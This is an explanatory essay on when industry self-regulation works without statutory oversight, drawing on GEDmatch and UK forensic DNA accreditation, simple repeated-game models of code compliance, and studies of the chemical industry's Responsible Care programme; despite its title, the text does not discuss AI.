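# When Industry Self-Regulation Works Without Statutory Oversight: Evidence from Genetics, Forensics and Frontier AI

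## What is industry self-regulation, and when can it be said to hold?

Industry self-regulation is an arrangement in which firms, or an association they run, write rules for their own conduct, monitor compliance and enforce the rules, with no law requiring them to do so. Advertisers, egg producers, newspapers and chemical makers have all tried it. Statutory oversight is the opposite extreme, in which a public body supervises the firms and legislation gives it the power to inspect, order or punish. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

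Two organisations that handle DNA sit near opposite ends of that range. GEDmatch is a website where people upload DNA data to find relatives. Police have used it to identify unknown suspects through their cousins, a technique called investigative genetic genealogy. On 18 May 2019 its owners excluded every account from police searches unless the user opted in, and lengthened the list of crimes for which police could search, as Science News reported in *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients’ data from police*. The Legal Genealogist's *Law enforcement matching now opt-in only* also reported that the old rules had changed the night before. No outside body had to approve either change.

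Under *The Accreditation of Forensic Service Providers Regulations 2018*, in force since March 2019, British police must send DNA profiling work to an accredited provider. A laboratory that supplies the National DNA Database must also tell UKAS, the national accreditation body, as soon as it plans to change its premises, equipment, protocols or key staff. UKAS then decides how much assessment the change requires in addition to the yearly one, according to its *LAB 32 Accreditation for suppliers to the UK National DNA Database* (2023).

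### From no rules to statute

Scholars have never used "self-regulation" and "co-regulation" consistently. In 2005, Bartle and Vass, at the University of Bath, tried to bring some order by sorting schemes according to how much public authority and law back them. Their five categories lie between no regulation and ordinary statutory regulation. *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the UK government, reproduces these categories and provides most of the examples below.

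| Category | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The regulator and the firms together operate rules that have statutory backing | Earned Recognition: UK vehicle operators share data with the regulator and get fewer roadside checks |
| Delegated | A public authority hands some of its statutory powers to an industry body | The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), for television and radio advertisements |
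| Devolved | Parliament gives statutory powers to a self-regulatory scheme | The General Medical Council, which doctors partly run |
| Facilitated | Government openly encourages a scheme but does not put the full force of statute behind it | The codes of practice of British pub companies before 2016 |
| Tacit | The state has little explicit role | The British Lion mark on eggs |

The first three rows are forms of co-regulation, in which industry does part of the regulating and a public authority approves, supervises or backs it. Facilitated schemes are harder to classify because government encouragement can range from formal endorsement to a minister's speech.

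The categories describe arrangements, and one organisation can run two of them. The ASA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members. ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation* explains that it regulates broadcast advertisements under contract from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and all other advertisements under a system that the industry set up and pays for voluntarily. The government case study *Regulation of advertising in the media* dates the voluntary system to 1962 and the Ofcom arrangement to 2004.

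The labels are also not always applied strictly. McEntaggart and colleagues call ARET, a Canadian programme on toxic emissions, cooperative, although it was voluntary and so only loosely fits the definition in the table. A scheme's category is also a poor guide to its performance. The egg scheme and the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates newspapers and magazines that choose to join, are both tacit. About 85% of British eggs come from the egg scheme. IPSO can fine a member up to £1 million, but it had never fined anyone when the review appeared in 2019.

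Firms tend to start both kinds of scheme in the bottom two rows when they expect government to legislate if they do nothing. This prospect is known as legislative threat, though some scholars call it the shadow of authority. The reviewers judge these schemes the most likely to set low standards and to lack effective monitoring.

### What a statute, an audit, accreditation and a licence each add

People who want more than self-regulation often ask for "accountability" without saying which kind they mean. External accountability is any duty to answer to someone outside the industry who can check the industry's conduct and impose consequences. Four instruments provide different parts of it.

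A statute adds a duty that a firm cannot escape by resigning, whereas a firm can withdraw from a voluntary code without breaching it if it dislikes a rule.

In an audit, someone other than the firm's own management examines whether the stated controls exist and work. This doesn't make the firm's commitments any stronger, and an auditor can truthfully report that a firm is keeping every one of its weak commitments. How far to trust an audit also depends on who pays for it. In a 2015 survey of private monitoring, summarised by McEntaggart and colleagues, Short and Toffel found that outside monitors are more lenient when the monitored firm pays them directly, when they face more competition for the work and when they have known the firm for a long time.

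Accreditation adds a recognised standard. An outside body formally declares that a laboratory or other organisation meets published requirements, which for testing laboratories are those of the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation is not compulsory in itself. UKAS's *Forensics accreditation* (2022) notes that a number of British organisations held it for DNA and fingerprint work before the law required it.

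Licensing adds the power to exclude. Nobody may operate without permission, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it. British doctors need a licence to practise, and since 2012 they have had to revalidate it every five years.

In practice governments combine these. The rule on DNA laboratories is similar to a licence but falls short of one. The Regulations require the police to buy from accredited providers, so a laboratory that loses accreditation loses its police customers but may go on testing for anyone else. Its results may also still be used in court, because the Regulations leave the existing law on the admissibility of evidence unchanged, according to their *Explanatory Note*.

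### Four tests of whether a code holds

An industry code is a written set of commitments that several firms adopt, whether or not anyone enforces it. A code can fail on coverage, compliance, effect or durability, and each needs its own test. Coverage is which firms join, and compliance is whether they follow the code. Effect is whether the harm that prompted the code falls, and durability is whether the code lasts when following it becomes costly.

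A code can have high coverage and compliance and still have no effect on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose ten companies run passenger boats on a lake where about four people drown each year. All ten sign a code that requires crews to show passengers how to fasten a life jacket, and inspectors who travel unannounced see the demonstration on 98 of 100 crossings. But people keep drowning at the same rate, because the deaths happen when overloaded boats meet bad weather and the code has no rule on loading.

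The companies then add a limit of 80 passengers per boat. Over the next two summers, which are wet, the boats seldom carry more than 60 people, so the limit costs the companies nothing, and deaths fall to one a year. The third summer is sunny, and 120 people queue for every crossing at £15 each. The limit now costs a company £600 a trip in lost fares, and in July the association votes to suspend it. This is a failure of durability, and a compliance check would miss it because the association suspended the limit before any company broke it. Anyone who judges a firm only against its current terms will miss this kind of failure, whether the firm runs boats or a DNA database.

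How much of an industry a code covers depends on what one counts. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* (2025) identifies GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA as the only consumer genealogy databases that permit police searches. If both signed a code on such searches, it would cover every consumer database that allows them, but a much smaller share of consumer DNA profiles. According to figures in Science News, the two held a little over 3 million profiles between them in 2019, while AncestryDNA held more than 15 million and 23andMe more than 10 million. The signatories would therefore have held roughly a ninth of the four companies' total.

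The share of firms that join can also be very small. In 2000 the EU's voluntary environmental management scheme had enrolled 6.5% of eligible companies in Germany, where the government offered lighter regulation in return, and 0.25% in the UK. When so few firms join, their good behaviour makes little difference to the industry as a whole. The Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, a chapter from a government taskforce on self-regulation, therefore treats firms' willingness to sign up as a condition for a scheme to work.

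Stricter self-regulation can cover fewer firms. After the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, the regulator IMPRESS met the inquiry's requirements but attracted only some small and regional newspapers. Another regulator, IPSO, met 18 of the 38 requirements by one count. A lenient code is not always worse, though. Potoski and Prakash have argued that small improvements by many firms may be worth more than large improvements by a few. Only measuring a scheme's effect can show which of the two it has produced.

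### Compared with what?

Even when self-regulation fails one of these tests, a statute might not have done better. Kidd (2022) argues in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections* that markets, government regulation and self-regulation are all imperfect, and that policymakers have to compare how they actually work in each case.

Kidd, a law professor who draws on Austrian and public choice economics, identifies two weaknesses in every kind of regulation: limited knowledge and self-interest. A regulator has to predict how very large numbers of people will respond to a rule, and no office can gather enough information to do that well. Self-regulation suffers less from this problem because firms know more about their own trade and have a profit motive for keeping rules up to date. Officials also have preferences of their own and industries lobby them, which leads to capture, where an industry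 shapes its own regulation at the public's expense. Kidd thinks self-interest is a somewhat worse problem for self-regulation, because incumbents who write the rules will tend to write ones that keep competitors out.

His case is theoretical, and he overstates parts of it. He thinks government regulators are "all but guaranteed" to reach the wrong conclusion, a claim that any successful regulation would count against. But the structure of his comparison is right, and the cases in McEntaggart and colleagues support the worry that both self-regulation and government regulation can be captured. ARET's industry co-sponsors got terms so lenient that the programme lost credibility. Financial regulation, where a public authority was in charge throughout, is one of the best-documented examples of capture.

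Self-regulation and legislation can also both be slow. Supporters of self-regulation usually claim that it is quicker than legislation, and it can be. The EU adopted the rule behind the UK's DNA accreditation law in 2009, and the UK brought its own version into force ten years later. In the pub trade, self-regulation caused the delay. The British government asked the companies that own pubs to stop taking advantage of their tenants, set a deadline, and gave them another chance when they missed it. Nothing much changed, and a statutory code followed in 2016. Trying self-regulation first means accepting whatever harm occurs before it is clear whether it works.

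How much that matters depends on the harm. The Australian taskforce concluded that self-regulation suits clearly defined problems with no high risk of serious or widespread harm to consumers, and the government checklist it used reserves self-regulation for cases where failure would have small consequences. Kidd is far less friendly to regulators, but he accepts that lawsuits after a rare and very damaging event neither deter it nor fully compensate the victims, so intervening beforehand may be the only way to reduce the risk. He also warns that advocates of regulation will then describe whatever they want to regulate as that sort of event. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the facts of a particular industry, namely how bad its worst plausible failure would be and whether anyone could repair the damage.

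It also matters whether firms want the scheme to succeed. In a statement following a March 2008 consultation, Ofcom concluded from existing schemes that industry approaches work best where the industry's incentives match the public's.

### What documents, interviews and figures can establish

Codes, contracts and terms of service show what a firm promised and, if someone has kept the old versions, when it made the promise. They do not show whether the firm kept it, because a firm can engage daily in a practice that its own privacy policy forbids.

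Interviews reveal more about practice, because people who work in an industry know which rules their colleagues ignore and which exceptions are never published. But interviewees have reasons to present themselves well, and researchers choose whom to approach. McEntaggart and colleagues found that much of the literature on self-regulation consists of asking firms why they joined a scheme. They caution that these surveys and interviews collect stated motives, which may not match behaviour.

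Only data on outcomes, such as accidents, emissions or infections, are direct evidence of whether self-regulation has an effect, and even then the cause can be hard to isolate. On the imaginary lake, deaths fell over two summers, but the boats were half empty anyway, so the passenger limit may have had nothing to do with it. The US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which firms must report their chemical releases, is a real example. Kraft and colleagues found in a detailed 2011 study that the register did help make industry cleaner. Many observers had credited this to pressure from public opinion, but the study found that the public took little interest in the register. Its main users were regulators, and part of the improvement came from ordinary requirements, monitoring and enforcement.

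Self-regulation is also hard to evaluate because firms choose whether to join a scheme. If members have fewer accidents than non-members, the scheme may have made them careful, or careful firms may have joined. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants to different rules. Among roughly 100 sources, McEntaggart and colleagues found only one experimental study, by Van Koten and Ortmann in 2014, which tested whether the threat of government punishment makes an SRO stricter.

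The reviewers began with 21 British schemes, described mostly in non-academic sources, then moved to academic studies from Britain and elsewhere, which they found through keywords, expert recommendations and the references in papers they already had. They excluded pure theory, well-studied schemes such as Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, and studies that tested whether a scheme worked without considering how its design contributed. It is unclear whether they also restricted sources by date, because the annex reports no restriction but lists sources from before 2000 among the exclusions, and the review cites a book from 1994. Their figure of one experiment in 100 sources is therefore a reasonable indication of how rare experiments are in this field, but not an exact measure. Because of the exclusions, the review also can't show what proportion of self-regulatory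 schemes succeed.

Its evidence on single schemes is also uneven. The British Lion mark is its clearest success, but the reviewers rely on a letter to a trade magazine, *The Grocer*, to show that consumers trust the mark. A 2017 decision by the Food Standards Agency, the government's food safety body, is much better evidence because the egg producers did not control it. The agency changed its advice and told vulnerable people that they could safely eat runny eggs produced under the Lion code.

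## Why would competing firms keep rules that no law imposes?

Following a voluntary code costs a firm money that a competitor can save by ignoring it. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that if the firm got nothing in return, rivals with lower costs would eventually drive it out of business. He doubts that altruism explains much self-regulation, because shareholders tend to remove managers who give their money away. Firms benefit mostly by avoiding new legislation, boycotts, lawsuits, and protests that make it harder to get permits.

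This explains why a firm might behave well, but not why it would need a code shared with its competitors. Outsiders usually can't tell which firms are careful, so a firm that improves alone can't count on getting the credit. They blame the whole industry for what its worst members do, or they single out the largest and most visible firm. Lenox and his co-authors call the result a reputation commons, by analogy with a shared fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest.

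A scandal at one firm can cause large losses for innocent competitors. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal cut the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6% and lowered the value buyers put on their cars by an average of $2,057.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, an average accident at one firm lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% within five days. That month, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the next five years the average loss rose to about 1.1%, then became negligible once the industry had a code, Responsible Care. These effects are small,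 and Barnett and King do not claim that they led firms to write the code. Fear of another Bhopal is a more likely motive. Nuclear operators had a similar fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," said the founding chairman of their safety institute.

A shared reputation is a public good because a firm benefits from it whether or not it has helped pay for it. Each firm therefore does best by free riding, saving the expense while the others behave well. Barnett and King found no sign that Responsible Care protected its members' share prices any better than those of firms outside it, so the outsiders seem to have benefited without paying.

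Maitland (1985) argues in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation* that free riding is why self-regulation "has never lived up to its promise". He thinks the problem is especially bad in the United States, where business is fragmented and the law makes it hard for firms to act together. In some other countries, a single national business organisation can coordinate firms.

### When keeping the code pays

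Firms that expect to be in the same industry for years may still comply, because they could lose the code if they breach it. A simple repeated game shows how much they have to care about the future for compliance to be worthwhile.

Suppose n firms of equal size adopt a code, and each pays c a year to comply. If all comply, each gains B from the industry's good reputation, for a net gain of B − c. If one firm alone breaks the code, it saves c, but the industry's reputation suffers slightly and every firm's gain from it falls to B(n − 1)/n.

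If B is larger than c, all the firms are better off with the code than without it. But if c is also larger than B/n, the benefit a firm gets from its own compliance, a firm that considered only this year would cheat.

Now suppose that the other firms always discover a breach by the end of the year and abandon the code for good, which leaves everyone with 0 from then on. Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to money next year compared with the same money now. If δ is 0.9, £100 next year is worth £90 today. A firm that complies every year gets a stream of payments worth (B − c)/(1 − δ) in total, while a firm that cheats gets B(n − 1)/n once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when

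(B − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ B(n − 1)/n

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (nc − B)/((n − 1)B).

With five firms, B = 15 and c = 10, complying is worth 5 a year and cheating is worth 12 once. The threshold for δ is 35/60, or about 0.58. Most firms would meet it if they discounted the future only for interest, since a 10% interest rate gives a δ of 0.91. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the firm won't survive to receive later benefits. If a firm has a one in five chance each year of going bust or leaving the industry, its δ drops to about 0.73.

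That is still high enough to keep the code, provided that breaches are easy to see. Suppose instead that the others detect a breach with a probability of only 0.2 a year. A firm that cheats for a year then collects its 12 and has a four in five chance of carrying on as if nothing had happened. It will comply only if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 0.8δ × 5/(1 − δ)

and the threshold rises to 0.875.

A big enough prize for cheating can do as much damage as poor detection. If detection is certain again, but the firm that cheats wins a one-off prize of 38, perhaps a contract that no firm could take without breaking the code, cheating is worth 50 and the threshold is 0.90. A penalty of 38 cancels the prize and brings the threshold back to 0.58. If the other firms had only a 0.2 chance of catching the cheat, the penalty would have to be 190 to cancel the prize on average, and the threshold would still be 0.875.

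The number of firms has little effect on its own. With the same costs and benefits, the threshold is 0.63 for ten firms and never goes above 0.67, however many there are. If small groups keep their codes better than large ones, it is probably mainly because their members can watch one another.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Firms differ in size. Lenox describes large chemical companies, such as Dow and DuPont, that kept supporting their industry's code while others free-rode, because they had more to lose if it collapsed.
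- The model shows only that compliance is possible. If every firm expects the others to cheat, each does best to cheat as well, so the firms also need some reason to trust one another at the start.
- Abandoning the code hurts the firms that carry out the threat. They may prefer to forgive a cheat, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.
- B is the benefit to the firms. A code that reassures the public without reducing any harm could pass this test as easily as one that works.

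### What fast growth changes

Growth makes the future more valuable, so a firm that wrecks the code loses more than it would in a static industry. If all the payoffs in the five-firm example rise by 20% a year, the threshold falls from 0.58 to 0.49. Economists who study cartels usually expect growing demand to help cartels last for the same reason, according to *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014), since cartel members also have to resist cheating on one another.

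But growth also attracts new firms, which may not sign. Suppose payoffs stay constant and the public judges the industry by the share of all its firms that comply. With five signatories and one outsider, each signatory's benefit falls from 15 to 12.5 and the threshold rises to 0.75. A second outsider raises it to 0.92. With three outsiders, a signatory pays 10 for a benefit of about 9.4, so the code isn't worth keeping however patient the firms are.

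Cooperation can break down even before a new firm enters the market. In *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, Vasconcelos modelled a cartel and found that the prospect of a newcomer could undermine it, even where the cartel could have survived after the newcomer arrived. When a member cheats, the others retaliate, which delays the newcomer's entry. Existing firms benefit from the delay, so they have less reason to fear retaliation.

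This result depends on how firms punish one another. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* finds that with better-designed punishments, cooperation is easier to sustain before entry than after. Neither result applies directly to codes of conduct, since firms that drop a safety rule don't necessarily make their market less attractive to newcomers, but a code's members still have to consider firms that don't exist yet.

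Growth can also enlarge the prize for moving first, because customers won early may stay for years. If the prize is 38 and payoffs rise by 20% a year, the threshold is 0.75, compared with 0.58 for an industry with no growth and no prize. Breaches also become harder to see when products change every few months, because even a competitor may not know what normal conduct looks like, let alone a journalist or a customer.

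### Customers who insist

Large customers can impose a code that suppliers would not enforce on one another. Stephen Maurer, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, argues in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) that self-governance seems to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins. Such a supplier has to sell a great deal to cover its fixed costs, so it can't risk losing a big customer.

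A code can survive even if some customers don't insist on it. Suppose each supplier has fixed costs of £9 million a year and makes £1 on every unit, so it must sell 9 million units to break even. Customers who insist on the code buy 32 million of the 40 million units sold each year. A supplier that dropped the code could sell at most the other 8 million, so it would lose money. If the margin were £3, a supplier would need to sell only 3 million units, and two suppliers could stay in business without the code.

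Maurer credits private initiatives of this kind with a 97% fall in dolphin deaths worldwide, although American law and diplomacy pushed tuna fishing in the same direction. He expects them to work best where a few large companies compete on quality and image rather than price. When prices are similar, shoppers can easily switch brands, so executives worry about bad publicity over fishing methods or coffee workers' wages. He also observes in The Regulatory Review that a successful standard should avoid raising the final price. Customers will therefore probably enforce rules on matters they notice, as long as they don't have to pay more for them.

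His three conditions are too strict as a general rule. Lenox counts nuclear safety among the successes of self-regulation, and the nuclear operators worried about one another's accidents and didn't need a big customer to tell them to act.

### Labels and the firms they attract

A code can also be what economists call a club, which gives its members something that outsiders can't have, such as a label that buyers trust. Suppose the label is worth an extra 7 a year to each of the five firms, and a firm loses it as soon as it breaks the code. Complying is then worth 12 a year, the same as cheating, so even a firm that doesn't care about the future gains nothing by cheating.

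Barnett and King give three conditions for a label to separate good firms from bad ones. Membership must be worth its cost to good performers but not to poor ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Buyers or other outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

A scheme that demands little of its members can attract the firms that most need cover, a problem called adverse selection. Following a recognised code can help a company in court because it suggests that the company wasn't wilfully negligent. This protection is most valuable to companies with the worst records, and they can get it with little effort if nobody checks what they do. Their presence makes the label less useful to good firms, some of which may stay out to avoid the association. Members may also take less care because they feel protected, a separate problem that economists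 call moral hazard.

The obvious remedy is to expel firms that don't comply. Lenox reports a comparison of four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members, unlike the less successful ones. Lenox speculates that expulsion explains the difference, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

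Expulsion is also close to the harshest penalty an association can impose. Older trading communities had more options. Some New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and judges at the medieval Champagne fairs had defaulting traders removed from the fairground. A modern association can't destroy a member's property, and competition law prevents its members from jointly boycotting a rival or raising its costs. Fines may also worry the competition authorities. A firm that dislikes its punishment can resign, so the threat of expulsion works only if membership is worth having.

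A voluntary programme without sanctions can end up with many members who do very little. WasteWise, which the US Environmental Protection Agency set up in 1994, asked organisations to set waste-reduction goals and report their results every year. The government ran it, so it wasn't self-regulation, but joining was voluntary and free, and members faced no penalty for failing to report. Only about 20% of members reported in 1999, according to *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005).

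Their survey of members suggests why. Organisations were less likely to report if they had joined because it was free, and more likely to if they wanted to learn about waste reduction and have good relations with the agency, which could see who had reported. Delmas and Keller also conclude that members that joined later free-rode more, perhaps because they had learned that nobody would punish them. I would not put much weight on this.

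Only 106 of the 947 members replied. The one group that reported significantly less than the first entrants had joined in 1999, and the survey went out that December, so some of that group may not have had a year's results to report.

### Professional norms

Some sociologists think formal punishment matters less than economists suppose. In their view, people who meet regularly start to care what their peers think, and shame or a shared sense of proper conduct leads them to follow the rules. Lenox doubts this, because informal pressure did not keep poor performers out of the American chemical industry's code in the early 1990s. His evidence covers one industry over a few years, and informal pressure may work better in a small profession whose members know one another's work.

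The WasteWise survey suggests that individuals make a difference. Members were more likely to report if their chief executive or president supported the programme, and Delmas and Keller think this is partly because such leaders put their own credibility at stake. They also note that a member of a large group risks little disapproval by doing nothing. Norms, like sanctions, therefore become harder to rely on when an industry grows quickly, because newcomers may not know the existing members or care what they think.

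### Six conditions

Andrew King, Barnett's co-author, has drawn up lists of what effective programmes have in common. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he puts direct sanctions first, followed by impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* he adds transparency and sophisticated stakeholders, meaning outsiders who can tell an effective programme from an ineffective one. An industry can build most of these into a code if it wants to. It has much less control over how many competitors it has or how much a firm can gain by cheating, so a list of conditions has to cover the industry as well as the code:

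1. The firms have a shared stake. A scandal at one of them costs the others enough that each would rather pay for the code than do without it.
2. The members are few, or something keeps non-compliant firms out of the market. A label can do this if buyers insist on it.
3. Breaches are visible. Other members, or an auditor who reports to them, can find out about a breach soon after it happens.
4. Sanctions bite. A firm that breaks the code loses something it can't recover by resigning, such as a major customer.
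5. The gain from cheating is modest compared with what the firm earns by staying in the code.
6. Victims are able to respond. They can take their business elsewhere, sue, or complain to someone whom the firms can't ignore. People who never learn that a firm has harmed them can do none of these things, and the industry's reputation then gives its members little reason to comply.

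## How have voluntary codes performed when measured?

Most industry codes are hard to test because nearly every firm adopts them at about the same time, which leaves few outsiders to compare with the members. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, is an exception. In the 1990s, roughly one in ten chemical firms required to report toxic releases to the government belonged to it, so researchers could compare members with more than a thousand other firms.

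### Responsible Care before outside audits

By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. The Bhopal disaster caused much of the decline. Polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 by adopting Responsible Care and making participation a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

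The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. They covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, dealings with neighbours, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The codes required certain procedures but let firms decide what results to aim for. Under the pollution code, for example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but it chose by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement with a scheme to use less paper in its offices.

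Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that at first there was no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any one firm was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and started giving one of its committees the names of members that were behind. Staff and board members then contacted those firms and urged them to do more, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association says it never expelled anyone.

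From 1994 a member could also volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that the firm had a system for meeting the codes, such as a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan would work. The firm owned the report and decided who could see it. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through a review.

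### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, weighted them by toxicity, and estimated how much a plant of its size and industry would normally emit. They then scored each firm by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that level. The 130 firms that took part in Responsible Care in 1990 tended to be dirtier than their competitors to begin with. Over the next six years, members improved more slowly than non-members.

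In one test, King and Lenox in effect compared each firm with itself before and after joining, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this test relies on firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

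The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up, so looking only at the fall in members' emissions could easily give Responsible Care too much credit. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led campaigners and other outsiders to concentrate on firms that had not joined. New government rules could also explain why non-members sped up, if the rules affected them more.

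Members' slow progress could also be a result of self-selection, if the firms that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, try to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not affect emissions at the plant under study.

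Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make membership of Responsible Care worthwhile for the whole company, which would bring Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing in Louisiana had changed. If the programme works, plants like the one in Louisiana should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. The study also used other predictors of membership, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

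Their data cover 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and their main measure is toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted about 20% more than others. Correcting for self-selection reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the kind of firm that joined. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. When they let the effect vary over time, they found significant increases of 7% to 9% and no significant reduction in any period.

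The two researchers published larger estimates in 2013. They found that total toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants, and that pollution intensity was 15.1% higher. The earlier 7% to 9% should be compared with the 15.1%. Pollution from the average plant in the published data was falling by 4% a year, so a 15.9% increase would cancel about four years of progress. The published analysis covers 3,278 plants and no longer includes a firm's membership in the previous year in its main list of instruments. The change in sample or the change in instruments could have affected the estimate, but it's not clear how much each contributed.

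The method also has a weakness, because it assumes that events at one plant do not affect emissions at another. If Dow applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the extra pollution there to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of a problem in their tests, but accept that no test can prove an instrument valid.

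The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution. Two teams used different methods and neither found a reduction. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for effects on particular kinds of plant, they found a significant improvement at only about 1% of participating plants. The evidence for an increase is less secure because the estimate changed from about 4% to about 15% between versions.

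### Accidents

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same pair, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using instrumental variables. They estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. With a simpler method, which matches members' plants with plants outside the programme that seemed equally likely to be in it, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though they calculate that even this saved $180 million a year.

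The larger estimate, a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants (85.9%) in process accidents and those linked to breaches of the codes, is hard to accept as it stands. The percentages imply a starting rate of about 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.7 of this narrower kind. The narrower kind can't outnumber all accidents at the same plants, so at least one of the estimates must be imprecise or come from a different sample. It's safer to conclude that accidents probably fell than to rely on the figure of 69%.

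If the programme did reduce accidents but not emissions, this was probably because firms had more to gain from preventing accidents. Unlike slightly higher emissions, an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and gets into the newspapers.

### What certification changed

Critics blamed the programme's poor record on the lack of outside checks, and the association eventually added them. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer showed that a firm was doing much beyond what the law required. The association announced an overhaul in 2002, and in 2005 it introduced compulsory certification, which required independent, accredited auditors to visit each company's headquarters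 and some of its plants. Members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew every three years.

Certification made no measurable difference to emissions. The published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It corrected for self-selection and found no effect on average in any of several models. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no significant effect.

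These results don't prove that certification was useless, because the 2013 draft treats every member as certified from 2005. Some had another two years to finish, which would make a real effect harder to detect, though a large improvement would probably still have shown up. The auditors, much like the volunteer teams of the 1990s, checked whether a firm had a management system and could show progress. They had no emissions limit to enforce because the programme had never set one.

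This may not be the whole explanation. ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification, also requires audited systems rather than particular results. Yet Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, in which plants certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Some plants may seek ISO 14001 certification because they already intend to improve, whereas every member of the chemical association had to accept certification or leave.

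Responsible Care still exists, and nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The leaflet reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members, so it doesn't show whether the programme caused the fall. Members' emissions also fell in the 1990s, when the programme contributed nothing to the decline.

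### Investors were reassured anyway

Responsible Care did protect chemical companies' share prices from one another's accidents. Barnett and King found that this benefit came from accidents at members' plants, which hurt other companies' share prices less than they had before the programme began.

They think openness is part of the reason. One city manager said he lost some of his fears after touring a member's plant and seeing how much monitoring went on there. The association had also improved its emergency centre, which connected people dealing with a spill with experts on the chemical involved.

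King finds this result disturbing alongside the emissions results, because the programme calmed investors without attracting more responsible firms or making its members improve. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports his concern that such programmes "may gain undue credence" with regulators and others who rely on them. For instance, a regulator may postpone a law because a reputable code exists, which leaves the public without the law or any improvement by the firms.

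The accident study makes this somewhat less worrying. If members did have fewer accidents, investors had some reason to treat each one as bad luck rather than a sign of worse to come. But people who lived near a plant and worried about its daily emissions still had no more reason to trust a member than a non-member.

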